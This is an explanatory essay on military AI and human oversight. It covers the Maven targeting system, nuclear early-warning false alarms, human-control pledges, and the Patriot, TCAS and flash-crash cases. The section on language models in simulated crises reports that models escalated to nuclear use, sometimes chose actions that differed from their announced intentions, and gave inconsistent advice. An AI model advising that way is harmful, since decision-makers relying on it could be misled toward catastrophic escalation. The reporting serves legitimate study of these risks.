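Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed.

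The Pentagon expanded Maven without waiting for the inquiry. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The number of users has doubled since January, when it was about 50,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". That is about 340 targets a day, enough to keep roughly 29 analysts busy round the clock if each target took two hours.

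Brian Hudson objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or account publicly for its methods after grave civilian harm. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, had already called the infrastructure for human review of AI recommendations "underinvested", according to The Decoder.

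More warnings will help with errors that nobody has noticed, but they will do less to prevent the failure that CNN's sources described, in which commanders approved the target even though a warning existed. To prevent that, the Pentagon would need a rule that keeps a flagged building off the strike list until someone has examined a recent image, with an exception for targets that pose an immediate threat. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database by itself, so if it flags another school, a person still has to change the record, or the building may appear again in the next war plan.

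## Nuclear alarms and the rule that a human must decide

Commanders could have taken the Minab site off the first day's list and waited for a new image. A warning of a nuclear attack leaves much less room for delay. A long-range missile lands within about half an hour, so a government that wants to launch its own missiles before impact has only that long to detect the attack, judge the warning, decide and send the order.

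The table shows a rough sequence for a land-based missile attack on the United States. The times are rounded estimates because the exact procedures are secret.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1 to 5 | Warning crews check the data and report how confident they are |
| 5 to 10 | Officers reach the president and explain the warning and the options |
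| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles as they come over the horizon |
| 10 to 20 | The president decides |
| 20 to 25 | Launch crews receive the order, verify it and carry it out |
| Just under 30 | The first missiles land |

The president therefore has about ten minutes at best. Other estimates are lower; the host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview with two former US officials, mentions five minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could land in 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave almost no time to decide.

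This time pressure is partly a choice, because the deadline exists only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours later.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. The simulation was meant to look realistic, so the screens gave little reason for doubt. Officers found the error by checking with the stations that ran the satellites and radars, none of which had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

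On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and NORAD's own sensors showed no attack. The cause was a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

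Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, describes in his memoirs one such alarm that almost reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a night-time call that 220 missiles were on their way, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he was told in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. It is not certain which alarm Gates was describing.

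The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

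Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors had worked properly and the errors had arisen in the computers, so officers could check the warnings against the sensors. In 1983 the satellite itself produced the false warning. Staff watching its images could not see a launch, but ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until several minutes later. Petrov judged the alarm false partly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it.

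### What Petrov's case proves

The case shows that a person can correctly reject a machine's high-confidence alarm under extreme pressure. Petrov could do so because he had knowledge from outside the alarm system. He was an engineer who understood the system's weaknesses, and he had an idea of what a real attack would look like. What Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access came mostly from his training.

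The incident does not prove that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the general staff would still have had to judge the warning, and the radars would have continued to show no missiles. His report mattered because it shaped what everyone above him believed, and an AI adviser would influence decisions in the same way.

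The case also does not show that human judgement is a reliable safeguard. Petrov later put his own confidence at about fifty-fifty. His argument about the five missiles also depended on luck, because the false alarm did not look like a full attack. The 1979 false alarm showed a massive strike, so the same argument would have made it more convincing. A different officer might have passed the 1983 warning on.

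### How much does an alarm prove?

Even a very good sensor can be wrong nearly every time it gives an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If it gives an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

P = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

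or about 1%. The sensor makes the attack roughly a thousand times more likely than it was before, but a thousand times a tiny number is still small.

If a second sensor of the same quality errs independently of the first, both give a false alarm on only one day in a million, and the chance of a real attack when both give an alarm rises to about 91%. But if half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, such as sunlight or shared software, two alarms mean an attack only about 2% of the time. The table gives the expected counts over ten million days with these assumed numbers.

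| Alarm from | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors that share half their false alarms | 98 | about 5,000 | 2% |

Two alarms are much weaker evidence of an attack if the sensors share even a few causes of false alarms. If only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, the chance of a real attack after two alarms falls from 91% to 47%.

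The absence of an alarm can be just as informative. If the first sensor gives an alarm and an independent second one does not, the chance of an attack drops from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Officers used this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980. Petrov could not yet do so, because a radar that cannot detect the missiles would give no alarm whether or not there was an attack.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a crisis with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack, a single alarm from the same sensor means a real attack about half the time. That justifies giving the warning more weight, but no one can measure the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, and a frightened government may easily overestimate it.

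### What a merged assessment can hide

An AI system that combines satellite and radar data could show a duty officer a single line, such as "attack, 91% likely". That figure is right if the sensors are independent. If they share half their false alarms, the true chance is 2%, but a system that wrongly assumes independence will still show 91%. An officer who sees the two feeds separately can at least ask whether one cause could explain both alarms.

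Testing may not reveal the mistake. With the numbers above, two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms would give a false alarm together about once in 250 years. A developer therefore cannot tell from a perfect ten-year record whether the right figure is 91% or 47%. Engineers would have to look for shared causes in the sensors' design, software and power supply, and repeat the search after each update.

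AI could also prevent false alarms. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing software to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of known launches, or recognise a faulty sensor. Such checks might have caught the reflected sunlight in 1983 and the changing numbers in 1980. They would probably have been less useful in 1979, because the data came from a realistic simulation and would likely have passed them.

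Supporters also hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A system with excellent test results can still make a rare mistake, and a single mistake in a nuclear warning could be disastrous. People must therefore check each alarm, which may use up the time the AI saved, especially if nobody can see how it reached its conclusion. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify a state's use of force against an attack that never happened.

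Whether the AI saves time probably depends on what it is for. If it finds the relevant radar record in two seconds, officers have more time to read the record. Giving them a conclusion instead saves more time, but only if they accept it without checking.

It is hard to know how much of this governments already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two defence researchers, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority for AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that armed forces are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions at all. That is reassuring about the launch order, but less so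 about the warnings and intelligence that lead up to it.

### What governments have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of these statements, which differ in wording.

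| Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US law, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
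| United Kingdom, 2022 | Human political control, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| India, February 2026 | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |

The US–China statement is the most prominent of these commitments and one of the narrowest. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its wording does not restrict AI that detects launches, analyses intelligence or recommends a response. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

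The American statute is narrow in a different way. It says that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. A president who followed a wrong AI assessment would still satisfy the statute if people carried out the order.

The word "informing" in the American commitment of May 2026 is broader, because it covers warnings and advice. The 2022 US nuclear strategy contained a similar sentence. But the commitment does not specify what the human has to do. An officer who reads the AI's merged assessment aloud to the president is in the loop, even if the officer cannot see the data behind it.

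The gap is at least partly deliberate. Chris McGuire, who suggested a commitment of this kind while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that calls to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether were "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and wants to restrict its use only in the decision to launch. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that an AI adviser could help with that decision too, by letting a president with only minutes to respond compare the military effects and civilian casualties of different responses more carefully than is possible now. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus" of responses that leave out better ones. The same system might do both, comparing several strikes well but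 omitting the option to wait for more radar data.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, with nearly 160 states in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which calls for human control and oversight of such systems. Fewer than 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and the few opponents included the United States and Russia. Neither resolution is legally binding.

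In 2026 governments mostly restated their positions. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle that a human must decide. Russia objects to the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

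### Fail-safe reviews and rules for the warning room

A fail-safe review is a regular, independent and comprehensive check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls on all nuclear-armed states to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that engineers could test it adequately and that human judgement would remain central. Williams thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. The private companies that build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

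A review could begin without an international agreement. Reviewers could feed the data patterns of 1979, 1980 and 1983 into a new warning system and see what it shows the duty officer. They could also disconnect one sensor without telling the crew, or give two sensors the same false signal. The most useful results would be how often the crew noticed and how many minutes it took them.

The review should also cover systems that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Misconfigured software for conventional operations could then cause a nuclear accident, or a government could mistake a cyberattack on conventional systems for an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

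Turning human control into a working rule is harder, and the proposals are less developed. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project with the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley, promises a menu of specific options. The false alarms and the calculation suggest what some of these rules might require:

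- Crews can always see each sensor's data without going through the AI.
- The AI's assessment states which sensors it used and which causes of error they share.
- A warning does not count as confirmed until two sensors with different physical principles agree.
- Somebody outside the warning centre tests these rules without notice.

The third rule can leave the president little time to launch before impact, because radar may not confirm an attack by land-based missiles until 10 to 15 minutes after their launch. A government has to decide in peacetime whether it would rather accept that delay or act on one sensor, because no one will settle the question well during an alarm.

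Agreements between states are also hard to verify because, as Vaddi points out, governments keep their military use of AI secret. Unilateral rules are still worth having, since a country that makes its own false alarms less dangerous protects itself even if its rival does nothing.

### Language models in simulated crises

Early-warning systems mostly use specialised software. In a nuclear crisis, officials are more likely to use language models for intelligence summaries, options papers and advice. Because no country has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, researchers use simulated crises to study what advice the models might give.

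In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the results, reporting that all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, in *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues note that this game had no nuclear options and that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models now several generations old.

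*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played as the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced one side's choice with a more extreme action to represent an accident, and only that side knew about the replacement.

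At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models were "sanguine" about doing so. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, although some of the paper's footnotes describe those two cases as deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

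The finding most relevant to decisions under time pressure is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time in games with a deadline, but only 17% of the time in games without a fixed end. It won 75% of the games with a deadline and none of the others. A government that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it very cautious. But the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

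### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory generally moved to the side that had chosen the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding brought no benefits such as trade, relieved allies or a grateful population. The models also received profiles of leaders, one of them unpredictable and risk-tolerant, and, in some scenarios, a warning that their opportunity might not return. Refusing to concede may therefore have been a sensible way to play.

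Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules and that each played both sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would recommend nuclear use under other rules.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that the rules matter. League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot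 say whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Another explanation is that the models' training text contains more writing about deterrence and coercion than about how crises end. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

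Prompts affect escalation too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple changes to Rivera's game substantially reduced escalation. But an organisation can also make an adviser more aggressive with a few instructions, perhaps without noticing.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, rather than in a game. They varied which country had the main role and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. The models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, and nuclear use alone in less than 2%.

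This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95%, which is the share of games that included at least one nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the rules, the models or the way each escalation provokes the next.

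The most worrying result for an AI adviser may be its inconsistency. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president's staff who asked only once would get a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. Asking five times is easy and would reveal this, but consistency doesn't prove good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

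The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use also depended on which country the models advised. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. It is impossible to say whether 10% is too high, because the scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered the same questions.

Simulations in which models play each other, however realistic, leave out the person who receives the advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and that concrete scenarios drawing on exercises with people are better. No published study seems to have tested national leaders or their staff with an AI adviser in a simulated nuclear crisis. The closest is probably an experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which West Point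 cadets identified aircraft, a task that did not involve nuclear weapons.

An experiment on early warning would be easier to run than a full crisis game. Researchers could give trained duty officers a mixture of realistic simulated attacks and false alarms, with ten minutes to judge each one. Half the officers would see the satellite and radar data separately, and the other half would see only an AI's merged assessment. Comparing how many false alarms each group passed on to the president would give better evidence about human control than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

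## When only seconds remain: air defence, collision avoidance and market halts

A nuclear alarm leaves a president about ten minutes to decide. Air defence crews, pilots and traders may have less than one minute, and engineers automated parts of their work decades before language models existed. Official investigators have closely studied three of these systems, which deal with slow human reactions in different ways. Patriot, an American air defence system, lets people veto the machine. TCAS, the collision alarm on airliners, gives instructions that pilots must now follow. Stock and futures exchanges pause trading when prices move too far.

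### Patriot, 2003: one minute to veto

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There are no friendly aircraft to hit at that height, but Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace.

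In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

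The battery's crew could see very little in that minute that contradicted the computer. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

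Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training also concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms. The crew had the power to hold fire, but nothing in their information or training gave them a reason to.

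Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, according to Hawley, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

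The new check had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist and air defence specialist, considers this hindsight bias because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

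### How much trust did Patriot deserve?

People often cannot manage ballistic missile engagements by hand in the time available, so there is a reasonable case for Patriot's automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths.

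But the board found that the largely automatic procedure and the crews' training to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack, not the war they were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles engaged. If a system misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a war with 200 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same error rate would produce one false missile for every 2,000 real ones. As with nuclear alarms, crews can't judge an alarm from the error rate alone and also need to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area.

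The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still had to authorise every shot. Requiring authorisation prevents hasty mistakes, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the 2003 invasion, so the restriction did no harm then.

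Crew training and staffing changed less. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army's air defence chief had worried about crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". Yet the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Testers continued to see similar incidents when exercises departed from the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

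Some of the causes lie in how the military buys software. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flawed acquisition and development contribute to accidents, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its cases. Hawley describes a similar pattern, in which most testing takes place when the design is nearly finished and little time or money is left to change it.

### Überlingen, 2002: two instructions at once

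TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, exchanges signals with equipment on nearby aircraft. It first warns pilots of traffic. If there is a risk of collision, it issues an instruction called a "resolution advisory", and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane from Bergamo were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table shows the last 50 seconds before they collided, as reconstructed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

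| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 33 | | The copilot says TCAS wants a climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
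| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 27 | | The pilot steepens the descent |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot objects again |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Adding a human reviewer would not obviously have helped, because the Tupolev already had five people in its cockpit, and one of them immediately noticed that the controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and mentioned it twice. The instructor, who was in command, followed the controller rather than TCAS. The mistake was understandable, since pilots obey controllers on every flight, this one had spoken first, and BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

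The controller knew less than either crew, because he could not see the TCAS instructions and his radar could not show that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years.

Technicians had also put the radar system into a reduced mode that disabled a visual conflict alert, and nobody had told the controller that it was off. The alert would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time to separate the aircraft. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it. Colleagues in Karlsruhe called three times without getting an answer.

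### Why the override made things worse

The instruction to descend would have been sensible if the Boeing had stayed level, but it became fatal because the Boeing was also descending as its part of a coordinated TCAS plan. TCAS can send either aircraft up and the other down, but if a person reverses only one of those movements, both aircraft go the same way.

Even occasional disobedience is therefore dangerous. If each crew independently follows TCAS with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, the chance that exactly one crew disobeys is

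2 × p × (1 − p)

With 95% obedience, this happens in about 10% of encounters, and with 99% obedience in about 2%. Two aircraft moving in the same direction may still miss each other, but only by luck. Pilots who override TCAS only when they feel sure can make everyone less safe, even if their judgement is fairly good.

In its analysis of TCAS, which a pilots' forum reposted as *Investigation Report May 2004*, BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure is for crews to follow a resolution advisory immediately and then report it to the controller. Clarifying the situation first could use up the time they need to avoid the collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization had already clarified in November 2003 that pilots should follow the advisory even when a controller says otherwise. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports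 that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, took the same position, except for fundamentals such as an imminent collision with terrain.

Binding machine advice is justified here for several reasons:

- TCAS has one narrow task, and it can measure whether another aircraft is on a collision course.
- Authorities certify the equipment against a common standard, so crews know what it will do.
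- The systems on both aircraft coordinate their instructions.
- A false alarm usually costs a short climb or descent, while a missed collision can kill hundreds.
- Neither the pilots nor the controller can usually get better information in the seconds available.

Patriot also had a narrow task, but a false alarm could kill friendly airmen, so obeying the system as pilots obey TCAS would have been much more dangerous.

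Requiring crews to follow advisories also carries a risk, because a crew that follows a faulty one may fly into danger it could have avoided. Engineers reduced one such risk in a later version, TCAS 7.1, which can reverse the instruction to one aircraft if the other does not comply.

### The crash of 6 May 2010 and its five-second pause

Financial exchanges stop trading when the price reaches a preset limit, without anyone having to judge whether a machine is right. The best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission examined in a joint report that September.

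At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but increased their own holdings by only about 200.

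The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, because the next trades would have pushed the price too far. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised, then began to recover.

A single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing makes it plausible. Five seconds was probably too short for many people to think anything through, but it was long enough for new buy orders, many of them from other programs, to arrive before the next sale. The market for individual shares had no comparable pause across all exchanges, and its worst trades came around the time of the pause and after it. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a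 cent and others at $100,000.

Regulators have since introduced longer pauses, which do give people time to think.

| Trigger under the US rules | What happens |
|---|---|
| A share reaches its price band, typically 5% or 10% from its average over the previous five minutes | No trades outside the band; after 15 seconds at the limit, a five-minute pause |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
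| It falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt |
| It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The halts at 7% and 13% apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, the 7% halt stopped trading on four days, but the index did not fall 13% on any of them.

### When people expect the halt

If shareholders believe that trading will soon halt, those who had planned to sell later may sell immediately, while they still can. Their sales push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

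China's new rules in January 2016 halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and for the rest of the day after 7%. On 7 January the market hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. The index reached the second about two minutes after trading resumed, and regulators suspended the rules that evening. Share prices were already under pressure, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rules caused. But the small gap between the thresholds clearly gave sellers a reason to rush.

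The American thresholds are further apart. In a 2021 review, exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without doing harm. Some of them had helped to write the rules they were reviewing, which is a reason for some caution.

Halts can also fail when they cover only part of a system. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Traders struggled to value funds when shares those funds held were paused, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. As at Überlingen, a safeguard that affected only one side made it harder for the other to respond sensibly.

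### Which answer suits a general-purpose adviser?

An AI adviser built on a language model meets almost none of the conditions that justify binding advice. The UAE Cabinet's adviser assesses matters ranging from farm charges to vehicle rules, so nobody can test it on every kind of question. Such models can also give contradictory answers to the same question, as Jensen and colleagues found when they asked about nuclear crises repeatedly. And two rival governments' advisers do not coordinate their recommendations, so obeying both could cause a conflict instead of preventing one.

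In an April 2026 paper, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explained why machine-learning systems are hard to certify. Patriot and similar systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas machine-learning systems learn their rules from data and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. For example, Maven's image recognition was trained mostly on images from the Middle East and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until the developers added local images. ARI wants suppliers to document training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon signs a contract. This would help buyers, but certifying a system for one use would give them little assurance that it works for another.

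Some narrow parts of an adviser could still give binding advice, particularly when the advice is to wait. For example, software that finds an outdated target record, like the one for the Minab school, could automatically keep the building off the strike list until someone has checked it. A false alarm would delay one strike, which is far less harmful than missing an error that might destroy a school. The same software should not be able to order a strike, because a false alarm would then do much more harm.

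ARI's main proposal is to give people more time to veto an autonomous weapon's attack, by having Congress require at least five seconds for the decision. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers, suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. Five seconds may be enough for a driver to recognise a familiar traffic scene, but an officer is unlikely to discover in that time that a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder.

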